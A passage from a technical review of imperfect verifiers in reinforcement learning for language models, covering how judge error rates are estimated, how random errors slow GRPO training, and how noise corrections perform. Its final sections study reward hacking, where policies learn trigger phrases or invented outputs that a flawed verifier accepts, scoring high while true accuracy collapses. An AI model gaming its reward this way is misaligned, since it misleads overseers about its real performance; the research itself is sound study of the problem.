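| Rejected | aρ− | (1 − a)(1 − ρ+) |

For a response with only a verdict, the probability of acceptance is the sum of the top row. The method searches for the values of a, ρ+ and ρ− that make all the observed counts most likely. (Shen and colleagues estimate a failure rate, but swapping "correct" and "incorrect" doesn't change the method.)

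Each error rate must stay inside a 75% credible interval calculated from the labelled set. If the judge accepted 2 of 20 incorrect responses, for example, ρ+ must lie between about 6% and 22%. The search therefore excludes error rates that fit the large set of verdicts but are implausible given the labels.

The limits reduce variance at the cost of some bias. If each interval contains the true rate about 75% of the time, both will do so only about 56% of the time. Shen and colleagues prove, for a simpler version that fixes the error rates at single values, that a mistake in those values causes a bias that more data doesn't remove. Such constraints therefore help when labels are scarce but eventually do harm as more labels are added. The proof doesn't cover the method used in the experiments, which calculates the intervals from the same labels that the search uses. It also shows that the limit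 on ρ+ matters more when most responses are incorrect, as with a weak policy, because a mistake about ρ+ then biases the estimated accuracy more than an equal mistake about ρ−.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods. This error is usually inversely proportional to the number of labels, so the reduction is equivalent to having roughly 10% more labels. A second version grouped responses by the judge's confidence and estimated error rates separately for each group. It reduced mean squared error by up to about 30%, equivalent to roughly 40% more labels. These gains are useful, but both versions still need labeled responses from the model being evaluated.

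### Treating the truth as an unobserved variable

Latent-class models try to estimate error rates without any trusted labels. The best-known, Dawid and Skene's 1979 model, treats each item's true label as an unobserved variable and several raters' verdicts as noisy measurements of it. An algorithm starts with a guess at the labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each rater's error rates. It then uses those rates to recalculate how likely each label is, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

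We can estimate a judge's error rates without any known answers by collecting several verdicts on each response. Suppose a judge with ρ+ = 0.10 and ρ− = 0.05 evaluates every response ten times, with independent errors. Most incorrect responses will get zero to two acceptances, and most correct ones will get nine or ten. A histogram of the counts has two humps. Their positions give the error rates, and their sizes give the policy's accuracy. When errors are independent, three verdicts per response are enough for these estimates.

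The counts can't show which hump contains the correct responses. This judge, scoring a policy with 59% accuracy, would produce the same counts as a judge with ρ+ = 0.95 and ρ− = 0.90 scoring a policy with 41% accuracy. The second judge has a J of −0.85, so assuming J is above zero rules it out.

The model also assumes that raters err independently given the truth. Zhang and Martinez (2026) tested this in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, on a task very close to reward verification. Seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged whether 250 responses agreed with reference answers. Each model judged every response ten times under each of three prompts, one of which withheld the reference, giving 52,500 judgements in all. On the easier of the benchmark's two parts, the correlation between repeated verdicts on the same response, given its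 true label, was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

Such a judge gives most responses the same verdict every time, including many that it gets wrong. This consistency makes a model that assumes independence overestimate the judge's accuracy. Zhang and Martinez fitted such a model in 42 settings, one for each combination of judge, prompt and part of the benchmark. Its 95% interval for ρ+ never contained the value calculated from human labels. It also underestimated ρ+ + ρ− in every setting, with a median shortfall of 0.31.

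The proposed alternative is a beta-binomial model, which gives each response its own probability of acceptance, drawn from a beta distribution whose mean is ρ+ for incorrect responses and 1 − ρ− for correct ones. One extra parameter sets the correlation between repeated verdicts. The model still requires J > 0 and needs at least five verdicts per response to separate correlation from accuracy.

On the easier part, the new 95% intervals for ρ+ contained the true value in 19 of 21 settings, but they were about twelve times as wide as before. Their average width was 0.53, about half the range of possible values. On the harder part, the intervals contained the true value in only 12 of 21 settings. In seven of the nine failures, the judges had no reference answer and J was zero or negative.

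The size of J largely determined how well the model did:

| J | Settings | Average error in estimated accuracy | Average error in estimated ρ+ + ρ− |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 14 | 0.335 | 0.620 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 0.120 | 0.161 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13 | 0.046 | 0.105 |
| Above 0.8 | 10 | 0.027 | 0.101 |

With a good judge, the model estimates the share of correct responses to within about three percentage points. Its estimates of the judge's error rates are much less accurate. If J is above 0.8, then ρ+ + ρ− is below 0.2, so an average error of 0.10 is more than half of that sum. That is too imprecise for an auditor who wants to know whether ρ+ is 2% or 10%.

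Simulations gave similar results even though the data followed the model exactly. With ten verdicts per response and a true ρ+ + ρ− of 0.25, the beta-binomial estimate was too low by an average of 0.02 when the correlation was 0.50, 0.10 when it was 0.75 and 0.19 when it was 0.90. Six of the seven judges had correlations above 0.7 on the easier part of the benchmark with the standard prompt.

In settings with J above zero, labelling 10% of the responses cut the model's average error in estimated accuracy from 0.122 to 0.027. But Zhang and Martinez chose the labelled responses so that the share of correct ones nearly matched the whole set, which an auditor couldn't do without already knowing that share. For one group of weak judges, labelling just five to seven responses seemed to reduce the error to 0.030. A random sample of seven from a half-correct set would estimate the share of correct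 responses with a standard error of about 0.19.

They advise estimating J from a small labelled sample before trusting an unlabelled fit. This is sensible, but the method then still needs some labels, because one can't tell from the verdicts alone that J is above zero.

### What votes alone can establish

The beta-binomial model allows only one form of correlation between errors. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, study what an auditor can learn if errors may depend on one another in any way. They argue that this is realistic because language models share training data and methods.

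Votes alone provide no information about accuracy, because correct and incorrect responses might receive exactly the same pattern of votes. The observed votes would then be compatible with any accuracy from 0% to 100%, and neither more judges nor more repetitions can rule out this possibility. Assuming that correct responses receive at least as many votes on average as incorrect ones doesn't help, since the two could still receive equally many. Requiring J to be strictly above zero barely helps, because J could be tiny.

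To narrow the range, the auditor needs outside evidence about the judge. Upper limits on its error rates are enough. If ρ+ is at most u and ρ− is at most v, then:

(p − u) / (1 − u) ≤ a ≤ p / (1 − v)

If a verifier accepts 60% of responses, limits of u = 0.10 and v = 0.05 on its error rates put the policy's accuracy between 56% and 63%. The earlier correction gave a single value, 59%, because it treated u and v as the true rates. The range is valid as long as the true rates don't exceed these limits, however the errors are correlated. Collecting more verdicts can't make the range narrower than this.

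Chen and colleagues tried this using verdicts from GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 on 1,000 items that experts had labelled as toxic or not. The experts judged 65.0% of the items toxic.

| Information used | Range for the share of toxic items |
|---|---|
| Votes alone | 0% to 100% |
| Vote counts and the judges' average error rates | 34.8% to 73.1% |
| Each judge's verdicts and its own error rates | 49.7% to 70.7% |
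| The same, with confidence limits on the error rates | 46.8% to 74.4% |

Keeping only the vote counts made the range nearly twice as wide, because a vote from GPT-4 was much better evidence than one from Claude 2. GPT-4 set both ends of the last two ranges, so the other two judges contributed nothing to them. The last row is the most realistic because it allows for uncertainty in the measured error rates, although Chen and colleagues recommend also measuring those rates on separate data.

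These ranges are wide for an auditor who wants to detect a five-point change in accuracy. Narrowing them requires more labels or stronger assumptions about how the judges err. Votes can't test the most important assumption because they look the same whether it is true or false, just as they can't reveal errors shared by a whole panel in Afrin and Shihab's model.

### Abstaining, with a guaranteed error rate

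An auditor can let a judge abstain on doubtful responses and try to guarantee the quality of the remaining verdicts, instead of estimating how often the judge is wrong. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) does this for judges that check factual answers without a reference.

The judge's token probabilities for "True" and "False" give each verdict an uncertainty score, and the judge abstains if the score is above a threshold. To set the threshold, the auditor runs the judge on a labelled calibration set. For each possible threshold, the auditor counts the verdicts the judge would give and the errors among them, then calculates a 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate. The auditor then picks the threshold that keeps the most verdicts while holding this limit below the target error rate. With a 10% target, for example, a threshold that keeps 200 verdicts with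 10 errors qualifies because the upper limit is about 8%. A threshold that keeps 200 verdicts with 14 errors fails because the limit is about 11%, even though the observed error rate is 7%.

When the judge is too uncertain, it searches the web and tries again with a second threshold, and it abstains only if it is still too uncertain. Badshah and colleagues tested four judges on two models' answers to questions from four datasets, using 100 random splits into calibration and test data. The average error rate was at or below the target in every configuration. At a target of 20%, web search raised one judge's coverage on a set of real search questions from 7% to 82%. Coverage was much lower at stricter targets. At 5%, no judge gave verdicts on more than 21% of the answers in any dataset.

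Even before training begins, the guarantee is limited because it applies to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, while the main experiments searched many pairs and kept the best. Badshah and colleagues also report a version that corrects for this search. The labels came from another language model that compared answers with references, so the guarantee covers only agreement with that model.

The guarantee also applies to the combined rate of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. Badshah and colleagues call this the false discovery rate, but it isn't the share of accepted responses that are incorrect. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts on responses from a policy that is right 5% of the time, and 50 verdicts are wrong. This error rate meets a 5% target. But if all 50 errors are wrong acceptances, the judge has accepted 50 correct and 50 incorrect responses, so half of the rewards go to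 wrong answers.

Training raises a more basic problem because the guarantee holds only if later responses come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Badshah and colleagues note that any change to the task, the judge or the model under evaluation requires a new calibration, and in reinforcement learning every update changes that model.

Even random error can break the guarantee. If the judge's confident verdicts have ρ+ = 0.02 and ρ− = 0.12, their overall error rate is 4% when the policy is right 20% of the time. It rises to 10% when the policy is right 80% of the time, so a guarantee of at most 5% error would fail because the policy had improved.

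Systematic error can do far more damage. Suppose the judge is confidently wrong about 90% of responses that contain a trigger and 4% of all others. If 1% of the calibration responses contain the trigger, the overall error rate is 4.9%. If training raises that share to 30%, the error rate becomes 29.8%. The judge doesn't abstain more often, because the trigger makes it confident.

To test one kind of change, Badshah and colleagues repeated the web searches on two datasets about three months later, when many of the results had changed. The old thresholds still kept the error rate below every target. But the search results hadn't changed in response to the judge's verdicts, whereas training uses those verdicts to change the policy so that more of its responses are accepted. Recalibrating on freshly labelled responses from the current policy would restore the guarantee, but only until further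 training changed the policy enough to invalidate it.

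## How error rates change what the policy learns

If a verifier's errors are random, J mostly determines how training with it affects the policy. In general, though, error rates alone are not enough to predict that effect.

### How J scales the learning signal

Under random error, a response's average reward is ρ+ + J·r*, where r* is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if not, and subtracting the group mean removes ρ+. If the policy solves a prompt with probability a, a large group leaves:

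average reward − group mean = J·(r* − a)

As long as J is positive, random errors therefore shrink the signal without changing its direction.

As Gupta and Joshi note, this is exact only for versions of GRPO that leave out the division by the standard deviation. Let q = ρ+ + J·a be the share of responses that the verifier accepts. The standard deviation of the rewards is √(q(1 − q)), compared with √(a(1 − a)) for a perfect verifier. After the division, the gap between the average advantages of correct and incorrect responses is this fraction of what a perfect verifier would produce:

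relative signal = J · √(a(1 − a)) / √(q(1 − q))

The table gives the relative signal for three verifiers that all have J = 0.3.

| Policy's accuracy on the prompt | Only false negatives (ρ− = 0.7) | Only false positives (ρ+ = 0.7) | Both rates 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 20% | 19% |
| 50% | 42% | 42% | 30% |
| 90% | 20% | 53% | 19% |

On a hard prompt, a verifier with only false negatives accepts very few responses, so the standard deviation is small and dividing by it enlarges the signal. A verifier with only false positives accepts 73% of the responses to the same prompt, so the standard deviation is large and the signal from the few correct responses is weak. At equal J, false positives weaken the signal more than false negatives do when the policy is right less than half the time, and the reverse is true when it is right more than half the time.

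### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad and colleagues used this signal to model a whole training run. They treat a prompt as a choice among recurring ways of answering it, some correct and some incorrect. Their mean-field model follows the average update and ignores random variation in which responses the policy samples.

In the simplest case there is one correct way and one incorrect way, and a single number z sets the odds between them, with a = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The average update changes z by η·a(1 − a)·J/σ, where η is the step size and σ = √(q(1 − q)). A small change in z then changes a by a(1 − a) times as much, so:

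rate of change of a = η · (J/σ) · a²(1 − a)²

Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so accuracy rises towards 100% if J is above zero and falls towards 0% if J is below zero. If J is zero, accuracy tends neither to rise nor to fall. Because of the factor a²(1 − a)², accuracy changes slowly on prompts that the policy almost always fails or almost always solves. If the policy never samples a correct response, accuracy stays at zero however good the verifier is.

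Rad and colleagues sum this up as "rate, not fate", meaning that the policy eventually reaches the same result with any verifier that has positive J, but takes longer with a worse one. They estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. When both error rates are 25%, which gives J = 0.5, the number of steps exactly doubles for a prompt the policy solves half the time. For a prompt it solves 10% of the time, the relative signal is about 33%, so learning takes about three times as long.

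To test the model, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped the unit test verdicts. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, with eight rollouts per prompt. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems.

| J | ρ+ | ρ− | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
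| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The three regimes appear where the theory predicts. In the last row, a J only slightly below zero eliminated nearly all of the model's ability to solve these problems.

In the two rows with J = 0.3, false positives reduce the gain more than false negatives do. Rad and colleagues connect this to their results for late training, where the remaining error after t steps shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if ρ− is zero and only 1/t otherwise. But those results imply the opposite, that training is faster when the verifier makes only false positives. The standard deviation is a better explanation. At an accuracy of 13%, the relative signal is 52% with only false negatives and 23% with only false positives, which roughly fits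 the gains of 3.2 and 1.8 points. This fit is weak evidence, because 13% is an average over problems of very different difficulty, and the 1.4-point gap amounts to about eight validation problems.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports the opposite asymmetry. When two smaller Qwen2.5 models were trained on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, false negatives lowered accuracy faster than false positives did. The formula gives this result for a policy that is right more than half the time. GSM8K is easy enough that this may explain the finding, at least for the larger model. There is probably no general rule that one kind of random error is worse than the other.

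### When slower learning leaves a worse model

Most training runs have a fixed budget, so a run that learns more slowly stops at a lower accuracy. The runs with J = 0.3 ended 5 to 6 points below the run with perfect rewards. Their accuracy was still rising when they ended, and Rad and colleagues take no position on whether they would eventually have caught up.

In the GSM8K study, more compute did not close the gap. The extra compute went to sampling more rollouts per prompt, which makes each update less noisy but doesn't make the average update larger. Under the theory, closing the gap takes more steps, so this result isn't quite a test of it.

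Training for more steps can itself reduce performance. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on the short Python exercises in MBPP with no added noise. The model's validation score peaked at 0.658 after about 60 steps and had fallen to 0.505 by the end of training. A policy that learns slowly has no time to catch up in a run like that.

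A penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which many training recipes include, changes the outcome even with unlimited time. The penalty pulls the policy back harder the further it has moved, and training settles where the pull balances the reward signal. In Rad and colleagues' model, this happens when:

ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(a₀/(1 − a₀)) = k · J · a(1 − a)/σ

Here a₀ is the starting accuracy, and k is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the policy starts at 20% and k is about 6.9, so that a perfect verifier takes it to 80%. With both error rates at 25%, it settles at 58%, and longer training makes no difference. (The coding experiments had no such penalty.)

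This may help explain some of the largest losses from random flips. According to Gupta and Joshi, the experiments in *Noise-corrected GRPO* used a fixed number of epochs, a penalty of this kind and no limit on how far one update could move the policy. Random flips in those experiments lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. In a short test, restoring the limit raised the noisy run's score by about 6 points, so some of the loss came from the training set-up.

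### Correcting for known error rates

If random errors distort rewards in a known way, an algorithm can try to undo the distortion. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives two ways to do this.

The backward correction reconstructs the reward that a perfect verifier would have given, on average. Solving the formula for average reward gives:

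corrected reward = (r − ρ+) / J

With ρ+ = 0.10 and ρ− = 0.20, J is 0.70, so an accepted response gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A correct response passes 80% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1. An incorrect response averages 0. This correction requires both error rates, and dividing by J also magnifies the random variation in the rewards, making it five times as large at J = 0.2.

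The forward correction reweights the gradient terms so that the average update points in the right direction, and it needs only ρ−. It gives an accepted response a weight of ρ− and a rejected one a weight of −(1 − ρ−). In the same example the weights are +0.2 and −0.8, so a correct response has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. An incorrect response has an average weight of −J for any ρ+, so training makes incorrect responses less likely and, on average, leaves correct ones alone.

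Cai and colleagues estimate ρ− during training by having a small language model recheck some of the responses that a rule-based checker rejected. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 responses, and a recheck of 60 of the 600 rejections finds 6 that were correct. At that rate, about 60 of the 600 rejections were mistakes. If all 400 acceptances were right, the checker rejected about 60 of 460 correct responses, so ρ− is roughly 13%. False acceptances by either verifier would distort this figure.

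GRPO's normalisation would cancel a backward correction applied before it, because it removes any constant added to all the rewards in a group and any positive factor that multiplies them. Gupta and Joshi explain that they therefore apply both corrections after normalisation. The same algebra suggests that corrections can't help much when errors are purely random. If ρ+ and ρ− are the same for every prompt, the uncorrected update already points in the right direction for each, and dividing by J has roughly the same effect as raising the learning rate.

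Reported gains with real verifiers are mostly modest. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues' method gains 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward, and the correction in *Noise-corrected GRPO* gains up to 6.7 points on maths. That correction uses one pair of error rates for the whole dataset and assumes that J is positive. On the coding benchmark APPS, it raised accuracy from 9.01% to 10.50% for one small model but only from 8.55% to 8.68% for another.

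A single pair of error rates can't describe a verifier adequately when some reference answers are wrong. On a prompt with a wrong reference, a checker that compares answers perfectly rejects every correct response, so ρ− is 100% and J equals −ρ+, which can't be positive. J can still be high over the whole dataset because it is 1 on all the other prompts. A correction based on the overall rates treats every prompt alike, so the updates on prompts with wrong references still point the wrong way.

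Zhu and Kang tested this with maths data in which half the references were wrong. They gave the forward correction the true noise rates, but it did not consistently outperform plain GRPO. Four other modified algorithms didn't either, and every one of them finished 3.1 to 7.3 points behind plain GRPO on clean data.

### Random flips and wrong answer keys

Plesner and colleagues say in their title that an imperfect verifier is good enough, while Zhu and Kang say in theirs that noisy data is destructive. Both groups deliberately damaged the rewards they used to train models, but in different ways.

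Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, where the reward was the share of three unit tests that a program passed. In the main experiment, each time a prompt came up, they reversed the test results for its entire group of 16 rollouts with probability p. Reversing every reward in a group reverses every advantage, so the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times its value without noise. This factor equals J because both error rates are p.

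With clean rewards, the average score late in training was 0.890. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered it by less than 1 point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about 2. The intervals are wide. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and it accounts for variation between training runs but not for the choice of the 90 validation problems. The best score in each run fell by 8 points at 40% and by 30 points at 50%. Even at 50%, where J is zero, the model improved on its starting score. The noise did not affect the reward's penalty for responses with no code block, so the model could still learn to format its answers.

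The same error rates lowered scores more when the flips were independent. With 10% of whole groups reversed, the average best score was 0.891. It was 0.864 when each response had its own 10% chance of reversal and 0.854 when each test result did. The last two figures each come from only two runs, but there is a good reason to expect the pattern. Suppose all 16 responses to a hard prompt are wrong. Reversing the whole group makes all of them pass, so every advantage is still zero. If each response has its own 10% chance of reversal, at least one passes 81% of the time, and the update then reinforces wrong answers that passed by chance, whereas with a perfect verifier GRPO would have learned nothing from this prompt.

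Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed the rewards for whole questions in a maths dataset. Gupta and Joshi report that with 40% of questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. The model therefore kept about 95% of the gain from clean rewards at J = 0.2, whereas models in Rad and colleagues' coding runs kept less than half at J = 0.3. A starting score below 5% suggests that Qwen2.5-7B had a lot to gain from finishing its answers in the expected form, which it might learn even from a weak signal.

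At a 50% error rate the model didn't learn, as expected from the theory. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J was 0.4 and learning should in theory only have been slower. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) attributes such differences to what the models had already learned. Qwen2.5-Math had trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text, and when the researchers trained a Llama model further on maths, its behaviour in reinforcement learning came to resemble Qwen's.

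Qwen models can improve even when the reward carries no information. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the limits on each update strengthen habits the model already has. Another is that the model had seen the benchmark, since when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, while a Llama model completed 3.8%. Either way, a good score on this benchmark after noisy training is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the rewards.

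Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with wrong ones instead of flipping verdicts. The wrong answers were Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own mistakes, taken from a dataset after Zhu and Kang had removed answers that were in fact correct. They then trained the same model on 12,769 of these problems. An earlier study that used the uncleaned data had scored within 5 points of training on correct references on MATH-500. With the correct answers removed, the gap was 9.0 points on MATH-500 and 8.5 to 10.0 points on other competition problems, including some published after the model's release. Rewarding the model only for putting an answer in the expected box worked at least as well as training it on the wrong references.

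The losses grew with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. The two studies hardly conflict at 10%, where Plesner and colleagues' best scores changed by −0.6 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +1.4 that includes Zhu and Kang's loss. At 50%, random flips lowered scores by 30 points, while wrong references lowered them by somewhere between 3 and 7. The tasks and measures differ, but part of the reason is that one percentage is a share of verdicts and the other is a share of references. Flipping half of all verdicts makes J zero. If half the references are wrong and the policy's incorrect answers match a wrong reference 30% of the time, ρ− is 50%, ρ+ is 15% and J is 0.35.

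Wrong references are a systematic error that rewards the same wrong answers in every epoch. Their effect also depends on how often the policy's answers match them. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, point out that a label can influence training only if the policy can produce responses that match it. Zhu and Kang's references were easy to match because the model already tended to give those answers. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than on clean data, and its responses became shorter and less varied. Given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than before training.

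When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as references, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model, even though by that argument references the policy can hardly ever match should do little harm. A possible reason is that GRPO magnifies rare rewards. A single match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87, which could be enough to teach a policy to guess. Zhu and Kang didn't test this.

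Zhu and Kang argue that random flips are an unrealistic model of noise because most verifiers in RLVR are deterministic. This seems right, and it also applies to many judges. The judges in Zhang and Martinez's tests gave highly correlated verdicts on repeated calls, so their mistakes also tended to recur. Showing that training tolerates flips drawn afresh each time is therefore not good evidence that it tolerates the errors real verifiers make.

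Human mistakes in reference answers had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on 600 database questions from BIRD, using either the original references, 62% of which needed correction, or the corrected ones. Models trained on the original references were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate. The forward correction didn't reliably help here either, and with one model it did significantly worse than plain GRPO.

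### Errors that a whole group shares

Rad and colleagues assume that verdict errors within a group are independent, given whether each response is correct. In Xin's 24,998 groups of eight rollouts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.56), which makes eight rollouts equivalent to 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.70 independent ones.

Larger groups would hardly help. At the same correlation, 16 rollouts are equivalent to 1.79 independent ones and 64 are equivalent to 1.86, so verifier errors don't average out within a group as independent errors would.

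The correlation varied with the form of the answer, from near zero for answers with units written as text and 0.09 for answers with trailing spaces to 0.47 for fractions, 0.66 for intervals and 0.69 for square roots. A checker that can't parse a type of expression will probably mishandle it in every rollout that gives the same answer, whereas a stray space appears in only some rollouts. In a partial run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the overall correlation was higher, at 0.66.

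Some of the 0.53 may come from shared prompt difficulty. Suppose a verifier errs on 75% of rollouts for one prompt in ten and on 3% for the rest. Even if errors are independent within each prompt, pooling the prompts gives a correlation of about 0.51. Xin acknowledges this but doesn't try to separate shared difficulty from errors that influence each other. The distinction matters less for GRPO than for statistical analysis. If error rates differ this much between prompts, J differs too, and a single value for the whole dataset can't describe what the policy learns from each prompt.

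An effective sample size of 1.70 also doesn't measure how much damage the errors do. When a checker rejects all eight correct responses to a prompt, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. If the checker rejects only four of them, training pushes the policy away from four correct answers. Xin recalculated the advantages under four rule-based checkers and found that switching from one to another changed the sign of any advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. The choice among these four therefore seems unimportant for most updates, but the comparison can't detect mistakes that all four share, and Xin didn't train a policy to measure the effect of those mistakes.

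## Which errors a policy can exploit

Two verifiers might each accept all of a policy's right answers and 12% of its wrong ones. The first accepts wrong answers at random. The second accepts any response containing a certain phrase, which appears in 12% of the policy's wrong answers. An audit before training would find ρ+ = 12% and J = 0.88 for both. Those figures stay the same during training with the first verifier, and the policy learns slightly more slowly than it would from perfect rewards. With the second, the policy can learn to write the phrase every time. Every response then passes, so ρ+ is 100%, J is zero, and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

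The harm depends on whether the policy can add the phrase to an otherwise normal solution. If it can, learning stops early. If the phrase belongs to a bad way of solving the problem, the policy learns that method and loses abilities it had before.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues produced all of these outcomes on one arithmetic task, adding and subtracting decimals (for example, 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756). A program can compute the exact answer, so they could plant an error in the verifier and still track the oracle reward, the average reward a perfect verifier would have given. They trained two main models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four rollouts per problem. The table shows the trained models' accuracy on 500 fresh problems.

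| Error planted in the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a certain LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
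| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues call the first kind of outcome "delay", meaning that the oracle reward lags behind that of a clean run but ends up close to it. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly had this effect. The label fits less well for the OLMo run with half of its correct answers rejected, which finished 13.5 points behind.

The 10% tolerance and "Certainly" led to a plateau, in which the oracle reward rises and then stalls. With the tolerance, ρ+ was close to 100% by about step 50, and from then on nearly every group of rollouts had identical rewards. Some of Qwen's rise to 64.3% before the stall may just reflect less random sampling, since it scored 53.3% before any training when the researchers lowered its sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6.

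With "python", the models collapsed, writing Python-like code followed by an invented output rather than adding the word to a normal solution. With "Certainly", they opened with the word and then did the arithmetic correctly. The main runs showed the same pattern when repeated with three random seeds, as did a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

Similar failures appeared when Arunkumar and colleagues trained a model to explain access decisions. A verifier that checked only the decision soon gave every response full reward, leaving 137 of 150 training steps with no learning signal. Another verifier, which did not penalize explanations for citing irrelevant features, did more damage. The policy began citing about eight features when three determined the decision, and its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667 while the verifier scored it at 0.940.

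### Conditional advantage and trigger frequency

To explain why "Certainly" and "python" had such different effects, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) · Σ A*_i, summed over the responses i in S_t

S_t is the set of sampled responses that contain the trigger, and A*_i is the advantage that response i would get from a perfect verifier. A positive C(t) means that responses with the trigger tend to be better than other responses to the same prompt. Suppose one of four responses is correct, so its advantage is +1.73 and the others have −0.58 each. If the trigger appears in the correct response and one wrong one, C(t) is about +0.58. If it appears only in two wrong ones, C(t) is −0.58.

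The researchers sampled 9,216 responses from the untrained OLMo model and listed three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then did 51 training runs, each with a different phrase as the trigger. The conditional advantage was positive in 29 runs and negative in 22.

| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Frequency before training | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
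| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

"To the result" and "reason step by" were about equally common, so an audit before training would have found fairly similar error rates. Training with "to the result" reached a plateau, but with "reason step by" the policy ended up repeating its instructions without ever answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage as "reason step by" but was half as common, and it did almost no harm. Phrases with positive conditional advantage led to plateaus even when they were rare, because the policy learned them along with correct working.

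Egashira and colleagues report conditional advantage and initial frequency as two separate factors, which is a safer reading of this result than Gupta and Joshi's summary that harm follows the product of the two. The sign of the conditional advantage indicates what kind of damage to expect, and frequency matters most when the sign is negative. The four examples don't fit a product. From top to bottom, the products are +0.033, +0.011, −0.008 and −0.017, so the run that collapsed has a product only half the size of one that reached a plateau.

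It is still a little puzzling that "let me verify" faded away, since the verifier rewarded every response that contained it. A result by Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, suggests an answer. They assume no false negatives and divide responses into correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, let s be the direction in which to move the policy's parameters to raise the log probability of that group fastest, and let q be the false discovery rate. Under an idealised, noise-free policy gradient, q grows exactly when:

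(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The second term can't be negative, and it grows as more of the rewards go to accepted errors, which makes exploitation self-reinforcing. The first term is positive if the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. For a phrase with negative conditional advantage, the first term is probably negative, because learning to solve the problems moves the policy away from the phrase. Such a phrase spreads only if q is large enough for the second term to outweigh the first. If every response containing the phrase were wrong, q would start at about 44% for "reason step by" and 27% for "let me verify". These values fit the two outcomes, but Moya and colleagues didn't analyse these runs, and their condition describes a single moment of training, so later updates can change whether it holds.

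The reliability of the trigger matters too. When the verifier accepted "python" responses only 80% of the time, training was badly delayed but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policies didn't exploit the trigger at all, probably because a wrong answer with the trigger then earns an average reward of 0.5, while honest attempts earn an average reward equal to the policy's accuracy. Honest attempts therefore earn more once accuracy passes 50%.

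Some triggers are also hard for a policy to learn to produce. In another experiment, the verifier accepted wrong answers whose length was in a certain interval. In most runs, ρ+ stayed below 30% and the errors only delayed training. The worst intervals were near 300, the average response length under clean training, where the policy was already close to the trigger.

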